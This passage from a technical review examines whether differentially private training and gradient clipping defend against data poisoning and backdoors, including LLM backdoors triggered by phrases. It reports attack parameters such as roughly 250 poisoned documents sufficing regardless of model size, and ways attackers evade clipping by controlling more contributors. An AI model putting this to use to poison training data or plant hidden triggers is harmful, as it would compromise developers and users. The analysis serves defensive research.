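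Ding and colleagues also give conditions under which the private network memorizes the random remainders. A larger n never helps meet those conditions, because additional examples strengthen only what the examples have in common. However, in their model the feature appears in every training example, whereas a trigger appears in a small minority, so n does not correspond exactly to the number of poisoned examples.

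The persistent trigger that Xu and colleagues planted in short questions would have a high s, so 25 examples might be enough.

### Does the number or the share matter?

Waheed and colleagues always used 67,349 records, so the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data rose together. The attack with 67 poisoned examples may have failed because there were too few of them or because they made up only 0.1% of the data. If the share decides the outcome, anyone assembling a training set can weaken an attack by collecting more clean data.

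For ordinary training, the evidence suggests that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and they tested whether the model would produce gibberish after the trigger.

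At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest model's.

Larger models might learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. Souly and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with different amounts of clean data. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 records hardly changed the backdoor's success rate.

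*SilentCall* reached the same conclusion with smaller data sets. No model trained on fewer than 750 poisoned examples acquired the backdoor, even when they made up almost half of the data. Successful backdoors became common from about 1,000. Clean data instead kept the behaviour tied to the trigger. When there were at least as many clean records as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models showed the behaviour on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger.

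The number of poisoned examples required varies greatly between tasks. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the attack succeeded about half the time with 19 poisons, or 3.5% of a set of roughly 550 examples. With ordinary training, Waheed and colleagues' attack needed between 6 and 67 poisons to reach that rate in a data set more than 100 times as large. These two results are consistent with the required number staying constant as the data set grows, although they come from different tasks. The hidden tool calls in *SilentCall* needed around fifty times as many poisons as the attack on the small data set.

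No one seems to have run a comparable experiment for private training, holding the number of poisoned examples constant while varying the amount of clean data. The ratio qk√T/σ gives a prediction for the part of the protection that comes from noise. The sampling rate q is B/N, where B is the average batch size and N is the number of records in the data set, so the prediction depends on what the developer holds constant as N grows.

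| What stays the same as the data set grows | Poisons needed for the same pull against the noise |
|---|---|
| Privacy budget, with σ above about 2 | The same number |
| Noise multiplier, batch size and passes through the data | A number that grows with √N |
| Noise multiplier, batch size and number of steps | The same share |

The first row follows from the finding by Sander and colleagues that ε nearly determines the ratio r for a single record. The pull of k poisons is then kr, whatever the size of the data set. In the second row, the number of steps rises in proportion to N, which partly makes up for the lower sampling rate. In the third row, the number of steps does not rise with N, so doubling the data halves every record's pull. It also roughly halves ε, so the attacker needs more poisons because the training is more private.

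The prediction accounts only for noise, but competition from clean examples could make the share of poisoned examples matter even at a constant ε. In ordinary training, a poisoned example that the model still gets wrong can produce a larger gradient, which offsets this competition. This may be one reason why extra clean data had so little effect in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Clipping prevents this offset by capping the gradient's size, so a fixed number of poisoned examples might become less effective under private training as the clean data grow, even though this does not happen under ordinary training.

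How poisons are distributed across batches could also matter. Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more poisons when many of them shared a batch. They suspect that a model must take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour. Large batches suit private training, and they usually mean fewer steps and more poisons in each batch. An attacker might therefore need more poisons, but Souly and colleagues tested only ordinary training and saw the effect only when poisons made up a large part of a batch.

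### Many poisons from one contributor

An attacker can get around a limit on each record's influence by planting more records. If the limit instead covers everything one person contributes, as in the Netflix ratings example, the result depends on how many contributors the attacker controls.

Researchers have mainly tested this in federated learning, where contributors train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to a random group of contributors. Each contributor trains it on their own data and sends back an update, which is the change in the model's parameters. The server then averages the updates and applies the result to the model. To limit each contributor's influence, the server shortens any update that exceeds a maximum length before averaging, and it can then add noise. Because of the length limit, a contributor with 1,000 poisoned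 records can't change the model more in one round than a contributor with one could.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested this limit in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, using handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with about 100 images each. Each round used 30 contributors. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s, so the backdoor depended on handwriting rather than an added marker. This attack is stronger than planting bad data because the attacker could also alter the update directly, and multiplied it by about 30 so that averaging with the other updates would not dilute it.

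With one attacker in every round, limiting updates to a maximum length of 3 stopped the attack and had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. In most rounds, at least 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so the limit rarely affected honest contributors. A limit of 5 did not stop the attack on its own, but adding a small amount of noise weakened the attack considerably.

Success depended on the share of contributors the attacker controlled and dropped off when that share was below about 1%. This is consistent with the results on constant numbers of poisoned examples in ordinary training, because when each round has a fixed number of contributors, the share determines how often an attacker takes part. The same happens in the last row of the table above, where batch size and the number of steps stay the same.

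*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2022) compares contributor-level with record-level differential privacy. In its first experiment, 2,400 contributors had 100 digit images each. Every round included 24 contributors, one of whom was an attacker. The attacker turned the bottom right pixel of each image white and labelled the image "0". For contributor-level privacy, the server clipped whole updates and added noise. For record-level privacy, all contributors, including the attacker, used DP-SGD on their own images.

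| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Updates clipped to 5 | 37% | About 90% |
| Updates clipped to 5, with a little noise | 16% | About 90% |
| Updates clipped to 3 | 7% | About 90% |
| Contributor-level privacy, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Contributor-level privacy, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |
| Record-level privacy, ε = 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| Record-level privacy, ε = 3 | 10% | 62–69% |

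The values of ε for record-level and contributor-level privacy are not comparable, because the first protects a single image and the second protects all 100 images from a contributor. Still, at ε = 3 contributor-level privacy stopped slightly more attacks and preserved more accuracy. Another practical advantage is that the server enforces it. Record-level privacy relies on contributors to apply it, and when Naseri and colleagues let the attackers skip it, the backdoor became stronger than with no defence.

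This experiment also shows how the choice of unit affects the test for memorization. The attacker's images shared one white pixel and one label, so the network could easily have learned a rule from them. Contributor-level privacy would suppress that rule anyway, because all the images came through one clipped update. If a backdoor disappears under this kind of training, this shows that it depended on a few contributors, but not whether the network would have stored their examples separately.

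Attackers can weaken this protection by controlling more contributors. On CIFAR-10, contributor-level privacy at ε = 2.8 reduced the attack's success rate from about 90% to 8% when each round had ten contributors and one attacker. When all 100 contributors took part in every round and ten of them were attackers, it reduced the rate only from 58% to 30%. On a collection of tweets, at ε = 2.2, the success rate was about 15% with one attacker per round and 35% when attackers made up 30% of contributors. The earlier *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) found that its attack still worked under contributor-level clipping and noise if the attacker controlled at least 50 of the 1,000 participants in a single round. Settings strict enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its real task.

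Attackers who control several contributors can also coordinate what those contributors send. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this coordination can restore a backdoor that record-level private training would otherwise weaken.

*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) derives formal guarantees that hold when the number of malicious contributors or poisoned records has a known limit. Stronger privacy gives a tighter bound on the attack's overall effect, but it does not always let the defender certify more individual predictions, because the added noise lowers the model's confidence in its predictions.

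Developers can apply the same idea to a central data set if they know who supplied each record. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) compares two ways of doing this, one of which is to train with ordinary record-level privacy and calculate what it guarantees for all of a user's records together. The general formula for groups often understates that guarantee. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ganesh, 2024) shows how to calculate it directly from the details of DP-SGD, and notes that standard software sometimes reports an infinite ε for groups because of numerical problems. *Generalizing DP-SGD with Shuffling and Batch Clipping* (2022) finds that the privacy loss of a group of g records can grow with √g instead of g when the records are spread over different training steps.

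The other way is to change DP-SGD itself so that it samples a few gradients from each user and limits the user's total contribution. With the film reviews, 3,367 poisoned reviews from one account would then count as a single contribution. If an attacker spread them over 3,367 accounts, this method would give no more protection than record-level privacy.

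## Does the protection come from the privacy guarantee or from gradient clipping?

DP-SGD's privacy guarantee requires both clipping and noise, but some of the clearest successes against poisons needed only clipping. Hong and colleagues defended against single poisons on Purchase-100 almost as well without noise as with it, and clipping alone removed the backdoor that Du and colleagues tested. The runs without noise had no privacy guarantee, so something else stopped the poisons in those runs.

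Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, argue that differential privacy is not itself a defence and that much of its apparent success comes from gradient clipping. They tested the two separately, using a private method without clipping and then a clipping method without a privacy guarantee.

### Privacy without clipping

The private method was objective perturbation, which Ma and colleagues had also attacked. It adds a random term to the loss that logistic regression minimizes. A smaller ε requires a larger random term. As ε grows, the term vanishes and the method becomes ordinary training, so comparing the two isolates the effect of privacy.

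This method doesn't need clipping because Oprea and Jagielski scaled every input to length 1. In logistic regression, an example's gradient is essentially its input multiplied by the prediction error. The error is never more than 1, so the gradient can't be longer than 1.

The attacker picked one test point and replaced five training records with copies of it that had the wrong label. Oprea and Jagielski ran this attack on a version of Ma and colleagues' artificial data set and on the MNIST images of 3s and 5s. They judged the defence by two measures. The first, vulnerability, compares the defended model with an undefended one. If L is the average loss on the target, measured against its true label, vulnerability is

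(L(defended, poisoned) − L(undefended, clean)) / (L(undefended, poisoned) − L(undefended, clean))

The words in brackets give the training method and the data. A value of 0 means the defended model does as well on the target as an undefended model trained without the poison. A value of 1 means the defence made no difference, and a higher value means it made things worse.

The second measure, friendly fire, captures the damage a defence does outside the attacker's target. For a given point, it is the probability that the defended model's loss exceeds the undefended model's by more than a threshold when both train on the same data. Here the threshold was 0.1 and the training data were clean. The table gives medians over the tested points.

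| Data | ε | Accuracy, ordinary → private | Vulnerability | Friendly fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 2 | 100% → 97.5% | 1.16 | 3% |
| Artificial | 1 | 100% → 95.7% | 2.00 | 11% |
| Artificial | 0.5 | 100% → 92.0% | 4.32 | 31% |
| MNIST | 2 | 100% → 97.2% | 9.23 | 19% |
| MNIST | 1 | 100% → 94.9% | 16.52 | 28% |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 100% → 91.4% | 27.28 | 37% |

Both measures got worse as privacy became stricter. At ε = 0.5 on MNIST, the median target's loss was 27 times as far from its clean, undefended value as it was with no defence.

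The vulnerability of 27 includes any harm that the random term does by itself, because the numerator compares a private model trained on poisoned data with an ordinary model trained on clean data. Suppose the target's loss under ordinary training is 0.05 on clean data and 0.07 on poisoned data, while the private model's loss is 0.55 on clean data and 0.59 on poisoned data. The vulnerability is then 0.54/0.02, or 27, although the poison raised the private model's loss by only 0.04, twice as much as it raised the ordinary model's loss.

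Those numbers are invented, but the results suggest that something similar happened. The friendly fire figures come from clean data, so the private models did worse on many points even without an attack. The group privacy bounds also support this interpretation. Five changed records can raise a private model's expected loss on the target by a factor of at most 12 when ε is 0.5, but by up to 22,000 when ε is 2. Yet vulnerability was higher at 0.5, where the bound on the poison's effect is tighter. The ratio was probably larger on MNIST because five records among some 11,500 hardly affect an ordinary model, which makes the denominator small.

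Oprea and Jagielski also found that the points most exposed to poisoning were the ones that private training harmed most. For each point, they compared the error that poisoning caused under ordinary training with the share of private models that classified it correctly. The correlation was −0.96 on the artificial data and −0.83 on MNIST, where they used the logarithm of the poisoning error. It is negative because the second measure is accuracy, which falls as harm increases. The likely reason for the correlation is that these points lie near the boundary between the classes, so a small shift in the boundary from any cause can change how they are classified.

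The results are compatible with those of Ma and colleagues, who compared private models only with other private models. Their theorem limits how far poisons can move a private learner from what it would have learned without them, but does not guarantee that an unpoisoned private learner is accurate. Oprea and Jagielski's comparison is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to deploy private training as a defence, because misclassifications matter whether poison or noise causes them.

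A test for memorization is meant to measure how much the private model learned from the poison, so it needs the comparison made by Ma and colleagues. Oprea and Jagielski's experiment therefore shows the need for a control without undermining the test. The attack success rate in a private model means little until we know how often private models trained on clean data make the same mistake.

### Clipping without privacy

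Oprea and Jagielski also trained on MNIST with clipped gradients and no noise, again with five mislabelled copies of each target. Without clipping, accuracy was 95.7%.

| Clipping norm | Accuracy | Median vulnerability | Targets with vulnerability below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 95.3% | 0.94 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 0.24 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 93.0% | 1.95 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 5.67 | Fewer than 25% |

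Clipping caused much less friendly fire than objective perturbation. At the three smaller clipping norms, the median friendly fire was zero, even with a threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.1. Oprea and Jagielski conclude that clipping offers some protection, though not in every case.

The evidence for that protection is thin. According to the appendix, this experiment used 20 targets, so the percentages for the three larger norms stand for ten, twelve and nine targets. If clipping had no effect, random variation between training runs would still put about half of the targets below 1. The median of 0.24 at a norm of 0.2 is more encouraging, but the middle half of the targets ranged from −0.50 to 2.08. The experiment also compared clipping with a different private method, not with DP-SGD with noise, so it can't show how much of DP-SGD's protection is due to clipping.

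Clipping to a norm of 0.05 fails because it shortens the gradients of the clean examples the model still has to learn from. With inputs of length 1, the length of a gradient is roughly the prediction error. A poisoned example whose label the model gives a 5% probability has a gradient of length about 0.95, and a clean example whose label it gives 95% has one of about 0.05. A norm of 0.2 shortens the first gradient almost fivefold and leaves the second unchanged. A norm of 0.05 also shortens the gradient of every clean example whose label the model gives less than about 95%.

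Clipping can support a formal guarantee against poisoning without any noise. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) track every set of parameters that an attacker could make training reach. For each batch, they calculate the largest and smallest possible change in each parameter if the attacker controls up to n examples in that batch and may have tampered with earlier batches. The range of possible values for each parameter widens with every step. If a prediction is the same for all parameters within the final ranges, no such attack can change it.

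This method works for ordinary training when the attacker can make only small changes to existing examples. It needs clipping to keep the ranges finite when the attacker can insert anything, because one example could then have an arbitrarily long gradient. The certificates are weak because they assume the worst case for every parameter at once, which no real attack could achieve. Useful results often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual.

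On MNIST with flipped labels, Sosnin and colleagues' certificates were never better than those of Deep Partition Aggregation, an older method that uses neither clipping nor noise. That method divides the training data into parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote. Each record is in only one part, so changing it can change at most one vote. If 90 of 100 models choose one label and five choose the runner-up, changing 42 records can't overturn the result.

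*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* shows that this method also technically satisfies differential privacy. If one of N models is picked at random, R changed records can affect the outcome with a probability of at most R/N, which corresponds to ε = 0 and δ = R/N. With 100 models, δ is 0.01 for a single record, which is far too large for good privacy in a data set of 60,000 people, but the same setup gives useful protection against dozens of poisons. Similarly, Razmi and colleagues found that PATE, another voting method, resisted backdoors best with its noise switched off.

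### Poisons that clipping barely weakens

If clipping stops poisons by shortening their gradients, an attacker who doesn't need long gradients should do better. Jagielski and colleagues found evidence of this while using poisons to measure how much privacy DP-SGD gives in practice.

Their method trains 500 models on clean data and 500 on the same data with k poisoned records, then uses a simple test to guess which data each model was trained on. By group privacy, with δ = 0, the test can return "poisoned" at most e^(kε) times as often for one group of models as for the other. The logarithm of the observed ratio, divided by k, is therefore a lower bound on the true ε. After an allowance for chance, 500 runs of each kind can't demonstrate an ε above 4.54, even if the test is always right.

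The first test used a standard backdoor, a white square in the corner of pictures from two classes of Fashion-MNIST. With clipping and no noise, the formal ε is infinite, but the backdoor never gave an ε reading above 0.11. Clipping may not be the only reason, because the main experiments used at most eight poisons among 6,000 pictures, which might be too few to teach a strong backdoor even under ordinary training.

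Jagielski and colleagues then used their own poisons, which depend more on the direction of their gradients than on their length. Across the Fashion-MNIST tests, their readings were on average 3.84 times as high as those from the standard backdoor. The next table shows how the readings for a small neural network depended on the clipping norm, the noise, and whether every run began from the same parameters or from the usual random ones.

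| Starting parameters | Noise | C = 0.5 | C = 1 | C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same in every run | None | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Same in every run | Enough for ε = 4 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Same in every run | Enough for ε = 1 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Random | None | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Random | Enough for ε = 4 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Random | Enough for ε = 1 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Jagielski and colleagues conclude that the readings depend more on the clipping norm than on the noise. This holds for most of the runs with random starting parameters. When every run started from the same parameters, the readings changed greatly with the noise but hardly at all with the clipping norm.

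The difference makes sense given how DP-SGD works. A smaller clipping norm C shrinks the poisons' effect and the noise by the same factor, so the poisons are no harder to detect. Random starting parameters also make finished models differ, and this variation does not shrink with C, so when C is small it can hide the poisons' effect even without noise. On Purchase-100, where training lasted longer and the starting point mattered less, the clipping norm also mattered less. With the usual random starting parameters, readings there ranged from 1.52 to 4.52 without noise and were at most 0.05 with enough noise for ε = 1.

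The calculation of ε does not depend on the clipping norm C, so two runs with the same ε can give a poison very different amounts of influence. With random starting parameters and ε = 4, the reading was almost seven times as high at C = 2 as at C = 0.5. A failure to learn does not explain the lower reading, since training accuracy was between 96% and 98% at every setting. However, these readings measure how well an observer can detect that poisons were present, and a detectable poison need not make the model misclassify anything the attacker cares about.

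### Varying clipping and noise separately

Noise itself sometimes protects the model. Xu and colleagues removed two text backdoors using noise without clipping, and Sun and colleagues found that adding a little noise strengthened the effect of clipping in federated learning. Oprea and Jagielski suggest that the noise in Sun and colleagues' experiments may have affected the course of training in a way the privacy guarantee doesn't describe.

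The study that most carefully separates the effects of the privacy guarantee and gradient clipping used planted secrets, which are closer to copied exceptions than to backdoors. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, added email addresses and phone numbers to the training data of four small language models. Each secret appeared between one and 50 times. They gave the models the text that came before each secret and checked whether they produced the secret.

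Each model was trained in three ways, with the other settings held constant: normally, with each example's gradient clipped to a maximum length of 1, and with the same clipping plus enough noise for ε = 5. The table gives the share of secrets recovered under the first two methods. With noise, the share was zero for every model and every number of copies. The last column gives accuracy on MNLI, a task with three possible answers about whether one sentence follows from another.

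| Model | 10 copies, ordinary → clipped | 20 copies, ordinary → clipped | 50 copies, ordinary → clipped | MNLI accuracy, clipped → clipped with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64.4% → 2.2% | 94.7% → 38.7% | 100% → 100% | 80.7% → 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 88.1% → 40.8% | 94.0% → 93.0% | 100% → 100% | 86.3% → 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.1% → 0.3% | 7.7% → 5.7% | 61.7% → 83.3% | 78.3% → 58.0% |
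| VaultGemma-1B | 0% → 0% | 6.3% → 0.3% | 45.8% → 45.0% | 63.9% → 32.4% |

Clipping raised the number of copies needed for LLaMA and Gemma-2 but gave no protection at 50 copies, and it made Gemma-3 reveal more. Clipping barely reduced accuracy. This fits an earlier speech recognition paper, *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better* (2024), which reports that clipping without noise tends to reduce memorization while matching the usual accuracy.

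Noise completely prevented the models from reproducing secrets, but it also prevented some of them from learning much else. VaultGemma's accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so its failure to reproduce secrets is hardly informative. Gemma-2 provides better evidence. In a second set of runs, with training settings chosen for each model, its MNLI accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 79.6% at ε = 8, while recovery of secrets repeated 50 times fell from 97.5% to zero. Its loss on planted secrets was also almost the same as on similar secrets it had never seen. Noise can evidently keep a model from memorizing a heavily repeated exception while preserving most of its accuracy on the ordinary task.

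The guarantee can't account for this either, since 50 copies at ε = 8 give a group budget of 400. The optimizer may be part of the explanation. Noor and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Shrinking all gradients by the same factor therefore makes almost no difference, so clipping can affect only the relative influence of the examples. Noise makes the typical gradient larger, so AdamW takes shorter steps in the directions that improve the fit to the data, whether it is learning secrets or ordinary tasks. This would explain why clipping alone did little harm to ordinary tasks but protected unreliably, and why noise protected effectively but reduced performance on those tasks. Repeating the runs with plain SGD would test this explanation.

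Under plain SGD, if every gradient is longer than the clipping norm C, halving C halves both the clipped gradients and the noise, which is the same as halving the learning rate. Razmi and colleagues varied the noise multiplier at a fixed clipping norm of 1.2, then varied the clipping norm at a fixed noise multiplier of 5.6. The second experiment also changed the amount of noise, so it did not isolate the effect of clipping. Neither accuracy nor the backdoor's success rate rose or fell steadily as the norm increased. Razmi and colleagues think differences in training settings help explain why earlier studies disagreed about DP-SGD, and point out that a defender who doesn't know the attack can't easily choose the best norm.

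A theoretical study also gives clipping and noise separate roles. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, analyse a two-layer network and inputs much like those in Ding and colleagues' model. They measure memorization by how closely the network's weights line up with an example's random remainder. Apart from constants, they show that this alignment is at least

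(growth over all training steps) × Λ − (a term proportional to the noise)

where Λ is the clipping norm divided by a measure of the typical input length in that class. Clipping slows the growth and noise disturbs the alignment. But the formula gives a minimum for memorization. A lower minimum leaves room for private training to memorize less, without proving that it does. Λ is also the same for every example in a class, so this part of the theory does not describe clipping that falls harder on a poison than on its clean neighbours.

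### Long gradients and memorization

*SoK* describes the gradient as a first approximation to an example's effect on the loss, and treats gradient-based measures as related to, but distinct from, memorization. A large gradient reflects an error during training, while the memorization score compares models after training.

Clipping can affect poisoned records that are not memorized and have little effect on ones that are. When a network first trains on digits with a trigger and a changed label, each has a long gradient because its label contradicts what the network has learned. If there are thousands of these digits, the network may learn a rule about the trigger, and each record's memorization score will then be close to zero. Clipping can still prevent the backdoor by slowing the network's first steps towards that rule. By contrast, a mislabelled image close to the boundary between two classes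 may need only a small change to the network's weights before the network fits its label. Its gradient may never be long enough for clipping to matter, but the image may still have a high memorization score because models trained without it rarely give it that label.

Suppose two planted images each have a memorization score of 0.9 under ordinary training, but the first has gradients of length 10 and the second has gradients of length 1. With a clipping norm of 1 and no noise, each appearance of the first image moves the model a tenth as far, while the second keeps its full effect. The first poison may then fail and the second succeed, even though the network memorized both equally under ordinary training.

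## If private training removes a poison, had the poison been memorized?

A memorized poison can survive clipping if its gradients are short. The reverse inference might still hold, so that any poison private training does remove must have been memorized. By Bayes' rule, a removal multiplies the odds that the poison was an exception and not a rule by

P(removed | exception) / P(removed | rule)

Suppose private training removes 95% of exceptions. If it removes only 5% of rules, then seeing a poison removed multiplies the odds that it was memorized by 19. If it removes 80% of the rules that have as few examples as the exceptions, removal multiplies those odds by only 1.2. Inferring memorization from removal therefore requires private training to remove exceptions but keep rules with few examples.

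### Planted secrets

There is good evidence that private training removes exceptions. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) developed a test that many later studies use. They added a canary, a made-up sentence such as "The random number is 281265017", to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small network to predict the next character. Nothing else in the news helps to predict the digits, so a model that reliably predicts them must have learned them from the canary.

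To measure this, they ranked the canary among all the numbers that could have filled its place, from the most to the least probable according to the model. The canary's exposure is

log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank)

With a billion possible numbers, exposure is about 30 when the canary ranks first and 1 when it ranks in the middle. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, interprets an exposure of about 1 as no memorization. The table shows some of the results. A lower test loss means the model predicts new text better.

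| Training | ε | Test loss | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, RMSProp | None | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| Ordinary, SGD | None | 1.86 | 9.5 |
| Private, RMSProp | 1,000,000,000 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| Private, RMSProp | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| Private, RMSProp | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

The canary's highest exposure in any private RMSProp run was 3.2, and a number picked at random would rank that high about one time in nine. Exposure stayed low even at an ε of a billion, which is too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

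The private model in the third row had far lower exposure than the ordinary SGD model even though it predicted news text much better, so a general failure to learn cannot explain the difference. Dropout and weight decay, two common ways to discourage overfitting, had no measurable effect on exposure.

Later tests gave mostly similar results. In *Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs* (2025), a six-digit canary came close to the maximum exposure of 19.9 under ordinary training and stayed far below it under the paper's private method. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google language model trained privately from the start, at ε = 2. Given the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages, the model never reproduced the next 50, even approximately, whereas every non-private Gemma model in the comparison reproduced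 some passages.

A model trained with differential privacy can still memorize a secret that is repeated enough times, if the noise is not too strong. In *Wide Network Learning with Differential Privacy* (2021), the ranks of planted phrases stopped looking random somewhere between nine and 15 copies, which the paper links to group privacy.

A recent experiment casts doubt on whether privacy itself reduces memorization. Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026), in *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs*, fine-tuned four small language models on 3,000 records from security scans, plus ten copies each of 20 made-up identifiers such as network addresses. The large batches that suit private training also mean fewer updates for the same number of passes through the data, so they added a run with large batches but no privacy. They measured memorization as exposure,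 ranking each made-up identifier against 100 similar ones. The maximum exposure was therefore 6.7, and random ranking would average about 1.4.

| Training | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | VaultGemma 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, about 2,400 updates | 3.49 | 4.48 | 4.98 | 3.60 |
| Not private, about 300 updates | 1.38 | 2.83 | 3.20 | 1.24 |
| Private, ε = 8 | 1.54 | 2.60 | 2.68 | 1.26 |
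| Private, ε = 2 | 1.50 | 2.51 | 2.92 | 1.45 |

Almost all of the drop already appeared in the non-private run with about 300 updates. That run also stored the model's weights less precisely, but another control changed only the number of updates and reproduced 66% to 132% of the drop, depending on the model. Adding privacy made no statistically significant difference. In the two larger models, exposure of secrets with ten copies stayed well above chance even at ε = 2, so private training had not fully removed them.

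This doesn't undermine Noor and colleagues' result, because they held the other settings constant and their noise still removed secrets repeated 50 times. But comparisons between private and ordinary runs should use the same number of updates for both. Otherwise, privacy may seem to have removed a poison when the model had less time to learn it.

### Real patterns with few examples

Private training also removes things that nobody would call exceptions. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained a network on the MNIST digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500 and leaving about 6,000 images of each other digit. Ordinary training reached 97% accuracy on new 8s and 99% on new 2s. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, accuracy fell to 77% on 8s but only to 98% on 2s.

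Accuracy on the 8s was 93% with either clipping or noise alone. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that without clipping, the 8s' gradients are long enough to outweigh the noise, and that without noise, even clipped gradients can still adjust the parts of the network that other digits don't use. A random batch of 256 contained only two or three 8s, so they had too little influence when training used both clipping and noise. Longer training did not close the gap, and when the training set had only 50 8s, the private network could not learn the digit at any ε below 10.

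The digit 8 is an ordinary category whose shape carries over to new images, so recognizing it is a rule in the sense used here. Private training weakened this rule when there were 500 examples and kept the model from learning it when there were 50.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar gaps elsewhere. Private training reduced accuracy more on darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of the 30,000 images used to train a gender classifier, and on tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of 61,000 tweets. Size was not the only factor, because the private model did well on reptiles in wildlife photographs even though they were a fairly small class.

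Later work also found that private training tends to reduce accuracy more for under-represented groups, though not always. In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), an under-represented class lost 68 percentage points of accuracy, while the well-represented classes lost 7. On two census data sets, however, the smaller group did not always lose more. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) tested a wide range of training settings and found that tuning them on private models does not reliably remove the gap. Some researchers had suggested that the gap arises because developers reuse settings chosen for ordinary training.

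Sampling small groups more often helps. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) reports smaller gaps between groups at the same ε, though overall accuracy on a dataset of celebrity faces was about eight points lower. The smaller gaps suggest that small groups do worse because they have too little influence on the model, not because private training cannot learn their patterns.

Privately trained language models show the same weakness with facts. VaultGemma scored 11.2 on a trivia test, compared with 39.8 for the non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size. On questions about everyday social situations, the scores were much closer, at 46.2 and 49.3. The two models also differ in their data and training recipe, so privacy may not explain the whole gap.

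Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 on AI, mostly about products and models that appeared after GPT-J's original training data ended. They chose articles that overlapped, so several would mention DeepSeek, for example. The model then wrote its own articles on these subjects, and an automatic checker measured how many of the model's claims the real articles supported.

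| Model | Supported claims |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% |

At ε = 8, the model showed no sign of having learned anything about these subjects. When Ramesh and colleagues varied how often a fact appeared, private models learned it only if it recurred several times. Under stricter privacy budgets, they did not learn it even at the highest frequencies tested.

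### Did the small groups depend on memorization?

A defender of the inference can answer that small groups lose accuracy under private training because the ordinary model had memorized them. Feldman's theory of rare examples supports this reply. Suppose a rare bird species appears only once in the training set, there are ten possible labels, and nothing else in the data indicates the right one. A model trained without this example labels it correctly 10% of the time. With δ = 0, a private model trained with it is correct at most e^ε times as often, so at most about 60% of the time when ε is 1.8.

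The mistake spreads because Feldman assumes that a model tends to treat new members of a kind as it treats the training example. He shows that this holds for nearest-neighbour methods and some linear classifiers, and argues that it probably holds for neural networks. In the simplest case, where new members get exactly the same treatment, the error above the lowest achievable is at least

τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples that the model gets wrong)

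where τ₁ is the average share of the population that belongs to a kind seen exactly once.

Small groups lose more accuracy because a larger part of their data consists of one-off examples. Feldman compares groups in which no memorization score may exceed 0.5. A group with 5,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples loses at least 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. A group with the same number of kinds but only 10,000 examples loses at least 3.5 points. A group with 50,000 examples spread over 25,000 kinds loses at least 3.1 points.

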